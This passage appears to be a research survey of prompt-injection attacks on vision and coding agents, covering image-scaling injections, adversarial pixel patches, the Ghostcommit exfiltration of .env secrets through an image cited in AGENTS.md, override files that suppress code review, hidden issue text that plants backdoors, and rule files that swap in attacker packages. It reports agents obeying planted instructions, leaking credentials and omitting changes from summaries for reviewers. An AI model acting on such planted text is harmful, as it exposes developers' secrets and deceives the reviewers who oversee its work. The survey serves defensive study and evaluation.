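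The attacker has to know which scaling method the target uses, and even which software library, because libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits worked this out by sending test images with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, then looking for the distortions each method leaves. It demonstrated the attack on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI agent Genspark, and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent for the terminal). It gave no success rates for any of these products.

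The Gemini CLI attack used image scaling to hide the instruction from the user and relied on automatic approval to hide the resulting action. The user had connected the agent to Zapier, a service that links online applications, through an MCP server. The server's default configuration marked it as trusted, so Gemini CLI approved every Zapier action without asking. When the user uploaded the image, the hidden text made the agent take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the email, even though the model was already following the instruction.

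An attacker may not need to identify the scaling method first. *Chameleon* (2025) reports an attack that adjusts the image according to the model's responses and succeeds 87% to 91% of the time, after an average of about 12 to 16 queries. That result is a year old and probably overstates the present risk.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured more carefully how often shrinking a picture reveals hidden words to a model. They generated 300 pictures of textures, such as foliage and woven fabric, with words worked into the pattern. Four models described each picture at 512 by 512 pixels and again at a smaller size. A picture counted as a success if the model reported the hidden words only in the smaller version. At 64 by 64 pixels, the average success rate was 58.75%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57.67%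 and Gemini-3-Flash at 54.33%. The average fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

For ordinary screenshots this is fairly reassuring. Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels divides each side by eight, whereas the older Claude models reduce a full-screen capture by a factor of only 1.3. An attacker who wants a bigger reduction has to supply a much larger image. But compression is a poor safeguard. Zhao and colleagues recompressed the images as JPEGs and resampled them in a separate test on a small Qwen model, and the attack's success rate went from 68% to 69%.

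A model that can report the words in an image may still not act on them. When web agents saw the same pictures, they took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% of cases with Gemini-3-Flash and 3.67% with GPT-4o, against baselines of 2.33% and 1.67%. If each figure covers the full 300 cases, the increases are five and six cases, which could easily be chance.

### Pixel changes without readable words

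The last technique doesn't use writing at all. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probability of a particular output. Repeating the calculation thousands of times yields a pattern of small changes, δ, that solves

**minimise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel value changed by more than ε**

Here x is the original image, f is the model, y is the output the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model is from producing it. If ε is small, a person sees an ordinary picture.

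Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, used this method to make "malicious image patches" for agents that control a Windows computer through screenshots. They hid one patch in a desktop wallpaper and another in a social media post, each covering about a seventh of the screen. The patches made the agent, which ran on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision, write short programs that crashed the computer's memory or opened an unwanted website.

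When Aichberger and colleagues optimised a patch for a single screen, it worked every time on that screen but never on a different one. They then optimised patches for 12 tasks and 12 screens at once, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. These patches succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials on tasks and screens that hadn't been used in the optimisation. They also included an approximation of resizing in the optimisation, so that the patch still worked after the agent scaled its screenshot. A patch could work on several models if it was optimised for all of them together, but it failed on a model that had been left out, even though that model belonged to the same family.

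*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested patches on newer open models and in a setting closer to software development. The agents visited either a page on GitHub Pages, GitHub's hosting service for project websites, or a copy of a Chinese developer blog. Each agent had a harmless job in the terminal, while the patch was designed to make it run a command that would, for example, copy a private login key or delete a folder. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's command in 84.5%, the agent's software recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the machine changed as the attacker intended in 20.3%.

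The attack's success rate varied widely between models. The full attack succeeded in 55.8% of cases with Qwen3.5-4B and in none with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, although UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's command every time. The patches were also sensitive to position. In one control test, a patch worked in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position and in none of 96 after Liu and colleagues moved it to eight nearby positions. Real pages change layout with the size of the window, so an attacker would struggle to guarantee the right position. Liu and colleagues also attribute some of the failures to browser rendering, cropping and compression.

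The larger obstacle is that the attacker needs a copy of the model. Companies keep the weights of their closed models secret, so an attacker has to optimise a patch on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Zhu compared such transferred patches with faint written text by asking the 72-billion-parameter Llava model to name the breed of the cat or dog in 500 photos. With pixel changes in both attacks limited to 8 levels out of 255, the tightest limit tested, the text produced the attacker's chosen breed in 37.6% of cases and the best transferred patch in 7.8%. At 32 levels, the figures were 76.6% and 12.6%. Zhu lacked the resources to optimise a patch on the large model itself, so the comparison doesn't cover an attacker who can.

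Transfer looks even weaker against 2026 models. Chen and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods on the same tool-call task. Two never succeeded on any model, and the third had a success rate of at most 10%. The researchers suggest that the methods do poorly because there are so many possible outputs. A model with a vocabulary of N tokens can produce N^L outputs of length L. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an output as long as the wallpaper attack's 33-token program, that is 10^165 possible outputs, and an attacker who wants a tool call needs almost exactly the right one.

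Results from *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* fit this explanation. Its pixel changes did transfer to closed models, with success rates of roughly 35% to 41% on GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. But the agents only had to choose where to click in a simplified shop, so the attack had to influence a choice between a few products rather than convey a command.

The technique can still work when the main model is closed, because the harness may use an open model to process images first. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) describes attacks on such components, including captioning software. The text-only coding agent in the first section, which uses a separate vision model, has the same weakness if that vision model is open.

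Attackers can also combine visible text with pixel changes. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) alters the pixels of an image of text so that models represent it more like the typed version. The attack optimises these changes on four open models and needs no access to the target model.

### How an agent comes across such an image

In the Gemini CLI attack, the user uploaded the image. A coding agent can also meet one in the course of its work:

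- **Testing a web page.** The agent's screenshot includes any product photos, reviews and profile pictures that the page loads.
- **Reading documentation.** The agent views a project website or tutorial with diagrams and screenshots in it. The pages in Liu and colleagues' test were of this type.
- **Handling an issue.** *MM-IssueLoc* (2026), a benchmark for finding the code behind a bug, groups the pictures in GitHub issues into categories such as error messages, screenshots of code, charts and log output.
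- **Checking a dashboard.** A monitoring page may display usernames or log entries that visitors typed. Once the agent takes a screenshot, that text becomes part of a picture.

The last case shows that an attacker doesn't always need to make an image. Any text field that ends up on a screen can carry the instruction, and Cisco also lists banners, dialog boxes, QR codes and document previews. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes agents that work from screenshots alone, without the page's HTML. Filtering the HTML would protect them only if it changed what appears on the screen.

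The attack's strength may also depend on how the image reaches the model. Chen and colleagues placed their images in the user's message. They expect the attack to be weaker when a tool returns the image, because vendors train models to give tool output less weight, but they didn't test this. If they are right, an issue attachment that the harness adds to the user's request is more dangerous than the same picture in a browser screenshot. *MM-IssueLoc* instead converts issue images into structured text before the agent uses them. An injected sentence could survive that conversion, but a text filter placed after it could inspect the result.

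No published test seems to have put an instruction in a bug report's screenshot and measured whether a coding agent obeyed it. None of the studies above used an architecture diagram either. Existing tests of malicious issues rely on text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub to five models, but it supplied them as titles and raw Markdown, where an image appears only as a link. *Twin Agent* (2026) added attacks to the written issue descriptions in SWE-bench.

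Apart from the Gemini CLI attack, the nearest evidence from images comes from the Ghostcommit attack and a test by Chen and colleagues. In Ghostcommit, an instruction file pointed a coding agent to an image containing further instructions (Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026)). Chen and colleagues simulated a public Discord chat with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. An outsider in the chat tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files, such as AGENTS.md, although its standing instructions warned it not to follow outsiders. Even after long optimisation, text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text combined with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

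Chen and colleagues then sent one of the images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. This was a single run, and the attack needed text as well as the image. But OpenClaw loads the overwritten file every time it starts, so one successful image can keep influencing the agent until someone notices the change.

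## Repository analysis: when project files and pictures become instructions

Coding agents load instruction files from the repositories they work on, much as OpenClaw loads its own configuration files. Anyone who can add a sentence to a repository's instruction files can therefore influence every later task. That sentence can also direct the agent to a picture. In July 2026, researchers combined such a sentence with a picture to make several coding agents copy a project's secrets into its source code.

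### How an agent explores a repository

An agent rarely reads a whole project. When a developer asks it to fix a bug or explain some code, it lists folders, searches for names, opens the files that look relevant and follows references from one file to the next. The harness also limits how much the agent reads at once. In OpenCode, an open-source harness, the file-reading tool returns 200 lines by default, so the agent has to call it again to read the rest of a longer file.

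An attacker who plants an instruction in an ordinary file therefore has to choose one the agent will open. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent opens particular files, in text-only tests. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in OpenCode and asked it to explain 100 open-source projects. The agent opened the README, a project's introductory document, in about nine in ten sessions. In a smaller test on ten of the projects, it opened a planted source file in 86% of sessions when the file was two folder levels down, and less often when it was deeper.

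Some harnesses include the GitHub issue in the agent's task, while others let the agent fetch issues and comments when it needs them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* reports that most agents receive the raw Markdown, which includes text that GitHub's web pages hide from people.

### Why an instruction file has more authority than a README

An instruction file reaches the model without the agent having to find it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the model's input at the start of a task as

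**I₀ = P_system ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user**

where ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. P_system is the harness's standing instructions, P_sr is the guidance in any skills and rules files, and P_user is the developer's request. READMEs and source code comments are absent from the formula because they enter the input only when the agent opens them, as the output of a tool.

The harness also presents an instruction file as guidance to follow. OpenCode loads AGENTS.md as system context, at the same level as the standing instructions. It looks for the file in the developer's configuration folder and in the project folder. The developer controls the first, but the project copy could come from anyone whose change the project has accepted, and OpenCode loads it without checking its contents. Day and colleagues say this is why AGENTS.md had the highest success rate of any entry point in their study, although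 they give no figure for it.

The security company Pillar Security described this problem in 2025 as the Rules File Backdoor. It showed that GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, treated their rules files as trusted configuration and did not validate them. In some variants of the attack, the instruction is written in invisible Unicode characters, so a developer who opens the file cannot see it.

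Codex also ranks instruction files by precedence, which an attacker can exploit. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes a text-only test with an automated review pipeline. The project's AGENTS.md contained ordinary development rules, including one against passing data from web requests to a command shell. A pull request added a package that broke this rule, along with a file called AGENTS.override.md that excluded the package from review. Codex followed the override file instead of AGENTS.md, found no vulnerabilities and approved the request. The pipeline required nothing else to merge it. When the same code arrived without the override file, Codex reported the flaw and asked for changes. The review prompt, which the attacker couldn't edit, was the same both times.

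The override file took effect before anyone had merged it. Isbarov and colleagues found the same weakness in live review agents. An instruction file can also enter a project through a dependency, without a pull request. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, showed how a compromised Go library could check whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, write its own AGENTS.md. The new file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit the change from its summary for reviewers.

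OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. The maximum damage is about the same with or without the agent, but the agent also writes the description that a reviewer reads first, so a change made through the agent is easier to hide.

Ordinary files can gain some of the same authority by imitating system messages. When Day and colleagues placed a plain instruction at the end of a README, the agent obeyed it in 2% of the sessions in which it opened the file. When they wrapped the instruction in text resembling the markers that gpt-oss-120b uses to separate system messages from other input, the agent obeyed in 20%, and its reasoning referred to the text as system instructions. The software that feeds the model had processed the imitation markers as ordinary characters, not as real control symbols. Day and colleagues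 explain this result with the work of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), who argue that models judge where text comes from by its style and position. If they are right, role labels protect less than they appear to, because an attacker can copy the look of a trusted message.

### Ghostcommit: an instruction file that points to a picture

Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group disclosed Ghostcommit on 11 July 2026. The group is at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Ghostcommit is a proof of concept that targets the .env file, where many projects keep API keys, database addresses and cloud credentials in plain text. Developers normally leave this file out of the repository, so an outsider can't simply download it, but a coding agent on a developer's machine can usually read it.

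The attack has a delivery stage (steps 1 to 3) and a triggering stage (steps 4 and 5), which may be weeks apart:

1. The attacker opens a pull request that adds an AGENTS.md file and a PNG image. AGENTS.md describes a harmless-looking convention, under which the agent should derive a build constant from a specification in the image. The text says nothing about secrets.
2. The image contains the actual procedure, written out in words. It directs the agent to read the .env file byte by byte and record each byte as a number.
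3. Someone merges the pull request. Nothing happens yet.
4. Later, in an unrelated session, a developer asks the agent for an ordinary feature. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image, follows the procedure and adds a constant made of several hundred numbers to the new code.
5. The developer publishes the code, and the attacker converts the numbers back into text.

The numbers are standard ASCII codes, in which K is 75, E is 69 and Y is 89. Secret scanners look for leaked credentials by searching code for strings with the typical pattern of a key, so they ignore a list of integers. *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, an article from Cyber Security News, describes a run in which Cursor, using Claude Sonnet, encoded the entire .env file as 311 numbers on the first try.

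When ASSET's pull request asked for the theft in plain text instead of in a picture, two automatic reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as high severity before the merge. With the procedure in the image, Bugbot reported no findings, and CodeRabbit's default settings exclude PNG files from review. A human reviewer sees the image listed only as a binary file and is unlikely to open it. The researchers wrote that "Nobody looks at images," so the writing in the picture did not need to be small or faint.

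Restricting the agent's network access would not have prevented this theft, because the developer carries the data out by publishing the code. But for the attack to work, the .env file must contain live credentials and be readable by the agent, which is less likely when a cloud agent works on a fresh copy of the repository. The attacker must also be able to see the resulting commit, so a private project is safer unless the attacker is a member. Finally, whoever reviews the new feature must accept a constant with hundreds of unexplained numbers.

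### Which agents leaked the secrets

ASSET tested eleven combinations of harness and model, ten of which Cyber Security News names:

| Harness | Leaked the whole file | Did not leak it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | None |
| Antigravity (Google) | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus, which wrote the secret and then deleted it |
| Claude Code | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 |

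Opus in Antigravity is a partial exception. It read the secrets and encoded them as numbers, then detected the attack and removed the numbers. The attack failed, but an attacker who could watch the agent's files as it worked would still have got the data.

Cyber Security News does not report how many times each combination was tested. If each was tested only once, a leak proves that the combination can fail, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that it is safe. A combination that leaks in 20% of runs would still refuse in 80% of single-run tests.

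### How easily the pull request gets merged

The attack works only if someone accepts the pull request. ASSET examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories to see how closely such requests are reviewed. According to NSFOCUS, 73% of the merged requests reached the default branch without substantive review by a person or a bot.

This figure probably overstates a stranger's chances. In an active project, many merged requests come from maintainers, who may not need anyone else's approval, and a maintainer is likely to look harder at a first contribution from an unknown account. Even so, an attacker probably often doesn't need an image, because a plain-text instruction also gets through when nobody reviews the request. The image helps in projects where a reviewer reads the text of each change.

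ASSET also built a prototype scanner that inspects images. It runs as a GitHub app and combines checks for invisible characters and suspicious code patterns with a small open model, Gemma 4, which reads the convention files and the pictures. The model fits on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory, so cost is hardly an obstacle. The scanner caught every malicious pull request in a stress test with fifteen classes of attack. In a second test with 80 pull requests it hadn't seen before, it caught 49 of 50 attacks, including every one that used an image, and flagged none of the 30 legitimate requests.

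That makes 79 correct decisions out of 80, which is a good result for such a small model. It also suggests that reviewers missed Ghostcommit because nobody had configured them to open pictures, not because pictures are hard to read. But the same group designed both the attacks and the scanner, and an outsider who knew how the scanner worked might get more attacks past it. Thirty legitimate requests are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since zero out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. That rate would make the tool a nuisance in a busy project.

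### What text-only tests add

Planted instructions have been tested on a much larger scale in text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how hidden instructions in outside files can let an attacker run commands on the developer's computer through the agent. Their earlier test, AIShellJack, used 314 malicious instructions in rules files against Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the most vulnerable configuration, the agent ran the attacker's command in 84% of attempts. That figure is a maximum and the tools date from 2025, so it is a poor guide to current rates. It does show how readily agents followed malicious instructions in files they were supposed to obey.

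Day and colleagues looked more closely at the place of an instruction in the repository. Their instruction ordered the agent to run a script that they had added to the project, and an attack counted as a success only if the script's output proved that it had run. They split the attack success rate into two factors:

**ASR = R × C**

R is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file, and C is the share of those sessions in which it followed the file's instruction. For an AGENTS.md file that the harness loads automatically, R is always 100%. For an instruction at the top of the README, R was 92.1% and C was 47.6% in projects with a simple structure, and the attack success rate was 44.0%. In projects with many interacting parts, R was 86.0%, C was 30.6% and the attack success rate was 26.5%.

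Most of the difference therefore came from what the model did after reading the instruction. Day and colleagues recommend a modular code structure as a low-effort defence, but their evidence doesn't quite support this, and a team that split up its files might see no benefit. They compared different projects without restructuring any of them, and the projects also differed in other ways, such as programming language. The success rate ranged from 22% for Java projects to 50% for Ruby projects.

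Folder depth had a clearer effect, and the researchers tested it directly by moving the instruction. Attacks succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction was in source files two folder levels down, where most of the real code was. The rate fell to 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four. At three levels, the rate fell mainly because the agent opened the file less often. At four, the agent also followed the instruction less often after opening the file.

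Defenders can also use instruction files. On ten of the projects, Day and colleagues added an AGENTS.md that prohibited running scripts found in repository files. The success rate of an instruction in the README fell from 25.7% to 10.2%, and in 17% of sessions the agent cited the policy in its reasoning before declining. Day and colleagues warn that an attacker could reword the instruction to get around the policy. An attacker who can add an override file, as in the Codex test, might remove the policy.

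All of these rates come from one fairly weak open model in one harness, with one malicious instruction. They also vary between experiments in ways that are hard to explain. The tests of the defensive policy and of position within a file used the same ten projects, but the agent obeyed 25.7% of the time in the policy test and at most 8% of the time in the position test when the instruction came at the start of the README. Comparisons within each test are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

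### How the developer's request changes the outcome

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the developer asks the agent to do, which the attacker doesn't choose. Zhu and colleagues planted malicious code in 20 real projects and had Codex, running GPT-5.4, carry out ordinary tasks in them. They varied the task, the wording of the request and the extra guidance the agent received across 1,920 runs. The malicious code tried to send a secret to a server the researchers controlled, and an attack counted as successful if the secret arrived. Like the workspace study, this one involved no images.

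| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was more than five times as dangerous as fixing a bug. To fix a bug, the agent reads and edits selected files, so it executes the poisoned one less often. The agent was also less likely to warn the user about poisoned test files than about poisoned installation files. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat test files as infrastructure to run rather than material to check.

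Unlike Ghostcommit, this attack does not require the agent to accept an instruction from the attacker. The malicious code runs as soon as the agent carries out the user's own request. A person who ran the test command without reading the files would be just as exposed. A model that never followed an injected instruction could still fail this test, as Claude did when it ran code from the hostile archive in the attack on auto mode.

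The difference may explain why defensive guidance worked in one study and not in the other. Zhu and colleagues gave some agents security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. Those agents raised more alerts, but the attacks' success rate did not clearly fall, often because the warning came after the code had already run. In Day and colleagues' test, the agent read an instruction before deciding whether to act on it, so a rule could influence the decision.

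The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short and vague prompts reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with the standard wording (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). Zhu and colleagues suggest both that vague prompts make the agent stop earlier and that they make it explore more thoroughly and discover the poisoned files, but these explanations don't fit together well. If the agent is simply doing less work, developers wouldn't want to use vague prompts as a defence.

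The low rate for bug repair is somewhat reassuring for the online shop, but an agent that fixes the missing photos will probably run the tests afterwards. If the developer explicitly asks for a full test run, the job becomes more like the riskiest task in the table.

### How much depends on the harness and how much on the model

Malwarebytes reports that the ASSET researchers found the harness, the software around the model, had more influence than the model on whether secrets leaked. The best evidence is that Claude Sonnet leaked the file in Cursor and Antigravity but refused to in Claude Code. The model was the same in all three, so the difference must have come from the harness or from chance.

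The harness could do this in several ways. It supplies the standing instructions, which may include warnings about secrets. It also determines whether the model receives a convention file as a rule to obey or as one more document, and whether the model can open pictures at all. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the convention and refused on the grounds that stealing secrets was inappropriate, so a failure to load the file can't explain that result. Opus never engaged with the convention in Claude Code.

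The file's name may also have affected the result. Day and colleagues use the name CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md, when they describe planting an instruction file for Claude Code. If the Ghostcommit convention was only in AGENTS.md, Claude Code may have given it less authority than Cursor did. Testing the attack with each harness's preferred file would make the comparison fairer.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect with text. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in Codex than in OpenCode. The ranking of tasks was more stable, and running tests had the highest attack success rate and the lowest rate of warnings in all four combinations of model and harness they tried, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

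The model matters as well. In Antigravity, Opus deleted the secrets that Sonnet and the two Gemini models left in place. The scanned-document tests in the previous section, which used the same set-up for every model, also found large differences between models. The Ghostcommit results can't show whether another company's model would have been safe in Claude Code, because all the models named for that harness are Anthropic's. Anthropic also develops Claude Code and its models together, so the refusals could reflect the models' training for that harness as much as the harness itself.

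The harness probably explains more of the Ghostcommit results than the model does, but each combination may have been run only once, which is too little data to estimate the harness's share. A model's published resistance to injection is of little use to a company choosing a tool until someone tests the model in the harness the company will use, with the same files loaded and the same kinds of task. Updating the harness could change the result even if the model stays the same.

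Claude Code's refusals are also specific to this attack. Ten days before the Ghostcommit disclosure, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, had demonstrated a different attack against Claude Code. The demonstration showed how an agent working in a clean-looking GitHub repository could expose the developer's credentials and open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the machine.

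## Code generation: vulnerable or hostile code that passes review

A stolen credential or a reverse shell does damage while the agent is running. An injected instruction can also act through the code the agent writes, causing harm later and on other machines. The agent that repairs the online shop's photos works in a temporary environment with little worth stealing, but its code will run on the shop's web server, close to the customer database, until someone replaces it.

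The code can contain a backdoor that gives the attacker hidden access. It can lack a security check, such as one that ensures customers see only their own orders, and anyone who finds the gap can exploit it. Or it can import a dependency that the attacker controls. A missing check is easier to pass off as an accident than a backdoor, because it looks like one of the many ordinary mistakes that agents make. All the experiments in this section used text only.

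### Insecure code without an attacker

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to write the part of a program that had contained the vulnerability, using a specification that did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1%.

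Wu and colleagues chose places where developers had already made a mistake, and for most of the tasks they favoured large projects with long fixes, so their results don't mean that three quarters of agent-written code is vulnerable. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three retested models gained 16 to 17 points. The agents can evidently write safer code than they do by default.

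Agents also spread flaws already in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Across 20 such pairs from five C and C++ projects, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. In a separate test with new web applications, the share was only 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbouring applications than with none. When asked to check their own vulnerable code, agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time.

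Sun and colleagues note that a deliberate attack would exploit the same mechanism, although no one planted the flaws in these tests. An attacker who gets one flawed function merged may get more copies of it without further effort.

### A backdoor through a GitHub issue

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, from August 2025, shows how a stranger could make GitHub's Copilot agent add a backdoor to a public project. The company built a small web application as the target. The attack has four steps:

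1. The attacker opens an issue asking for Spanish and French versions of the site. The issue also contains text inside an HTML tag meant for pictures. GitHub's web page doesn't display this text, but Copilot receives it.
2. A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot. The hidden text imitates an earlier conversation in which the user requests a secret security script and the assistant agrees to run it.
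3. Copilot downloads and runs the script, which alters the project's lock file, a long machine-written list of the exact dependencies to install. One entry now points to the attacker's version of a legitimate package.
4. The maintainer merges the pull request and deploys the application. The attacker can now run commands on the server by sending it specially marked web requests.

Trail of Bits asked for translations because they require a new package, so a reviewer would expect the lock file to change. Programmers rarely read lock files closely. Copilot's firewall didn't block the script because it was on GitHub's file-hosting service, which the firewall allowed by default.

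This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate, and Copilot has changed since. GitHub says it filters hidden characters from issues before Copilot receives them, and gives HTML comments as an example. Trail of Bits had already found that Copilot never received HTML comments, and used the picture tag instead.

*Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a related attack, in which a feature request led Copilot to introduce a pipeline flaw that the attacker could trigger from an ordinary account. The maintainer could not have caught the malicious text by reading the issue carefully before assigning it, because the text wasn't visible even in the raw content from GitHub's API. An attacker who can edit an instruction file needs less effort. Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* shows that one line in such a file is enough to make Copilot add backdoor code to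 a Go program.

### Missing checks presented as a convention

A less conspicuous attack is to persuade the agent that a security check is bad style. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested this in October 2026, in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, using instruction files, which they call memory files. For each of 12 types of weakness, they wrote two files of engineering advice for C and C++. One recommended leaving out defensive checks, on the grounds that parts of a program should trust data they receive from each other, and the other demanded that the checks be included. Neither file used words such as "security" or "attack".

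Three agents then completed 36 tasks from real projects, once without a file and once with each version. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A result counted as secure if an input known to crash the vulnerable program no longer caused a memory error.

The files had no clear effect. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, and it was higher with the malicious file in four of the six comparisons. The researchers also compared 204 pairs of results, one with a file and one without. In 30 pairs only one result was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written with the file.

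This is weak evidence about any one agent, because a change of up to five tasks out of 36, or 14 percentage points, could be chance. The pooled result is stronger evidence. If the 204 pairs were independent, the even split would be consistent with an average drop in security of up to about 5 points at 95% confidence. The true limit is somewhat higher because both versions of the file share the same baseline runs. A large average effect on these agents is still unlikely, though a moderate effect on one of them is possible.

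One possible reason is that agents write many checks out of habit, and general advice may not override that habit. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on flaws that careful programming prevents anyway, such as missing bounds checks. All the tasks were in C and C++, where such flaws are common. The same result may not hold for access rules in a web shop, where agents often omit the check even without an attack.

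The agents also differed in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote that it had added no extra checks because of the instructions in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause an error. A reviewer who read that message would have found both the flaw and its cause. The two OpenCode agents mentioned the file mostly in their reasoning, which developers may never open. In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in the final message in only four of them.

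Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. Security was worse than the baseline in three of those 18 sessions and better in two. In one of the three, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file and still wrote vulnerable code, but with only one run per task, that could be an ordinary mistake.

### A dependency the attacker controls

Language models sometimes import packages that don't exist, an error known as package hallucination. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can choose which package an agent imports. Developers often download ready-made instruction files, or rule files, from public collections. The attacker adds a passage to one of these files that makes agents replace a popular package, such as NumPy, with a similarly named one that the attacker has published.

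Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the passage over 20 rounds, keeping the versions that worked best on practice tasks. They tested it with harmless packages on a private registry and let the agents work without asking for approval. Across five open models and five packages, agents imported the attacker's package in an average of 79.29% of tasks, and the finished program also ran the package's code in 67.68%.

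Those figures come from a favourable setting for the attacker. The agents wrote single files from scratch, and the attacker had practised on the same combination of model and harness. Results for other targets varied widely:

| Target | Share of tasks that imported the attacker's package |
|---|---|
| Cursor, with two model settings | 69% to 98%, depending on the package |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 39% to 98% |
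| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 31% to 59% |
| Changes across existing repositories | 18.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to the online shop, but it covers only 43 tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the amount of surrounding code, which makes the injected passage a smaller part of the input. Existing code also already has its imports, so an agent restructuring it probably chooses packages less often.

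Their closer look at Claude Code shows that the attack's success depended heavily on the environment. In 87 tasks that needed NumPy, the attack succeeded 27 times, including three in which the agent recognised the passage as an attack and complied anyway. The agent refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and ignored the passage in 11. In the remaining 33, it imported the attacker's package, got an error because the package wasn't installed, and went back to NumPy. If the package had already been installed, the attack might have succeeded in as many as 60 of the 87 tasks (69%).

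Automatic detectors did poorly on the malicious rule files. Wang and colleagues tested five on 100 clean and 100 malicious files. The detector that caught the most attacks missed 20% of the malicious files and flagged 34% of the clean ones. Another missed 21% and flagged 11%. Clean rule files also consist of instructions to an agent, so a detector that looks for instructions will flag many of them.

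Both attacks used instruction files, but the package attack worked far better than the advice to omit checks. An instruction to use a named package is concrete, and the agent can follow it in one line. Wang and colleagues also optimised their passage much more heavily. The two studies used different models and programming languages as well, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

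### NVIDIA's Codex attack and OpenAI's reply

An attacker may already control a dependency and use it to direct the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes such an attack on Codex step by step. The target was a small Go program that used a malicious library written by NVIDIA's team. A developer asked Codex, running without internet access, to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library checked for a setting found in Codex environments and then wrote its own AGENTS.md.

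Codex added the delay and a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it, and the pull request summary omitted the delay. The planted file also instructed Codex to ignore the developer's request, which made the demonstration less stealthy than it could have been. The code NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, which a real developer would probably notice.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked whether a reviewer would see the modified code. By 19 August it had decided not to make any changes, reasoning that a compromised dependency is already about as dangerous on its own. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but argues that redirecting an agent adds a new dimension to the risk from suppliers' code.

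OpenAI's argument is strong for this demonstration. The library is part of the finished program, so it could cause a delay itself whenever the program runs. It could also have edited the source code directly, just as it created AGENTS.md.

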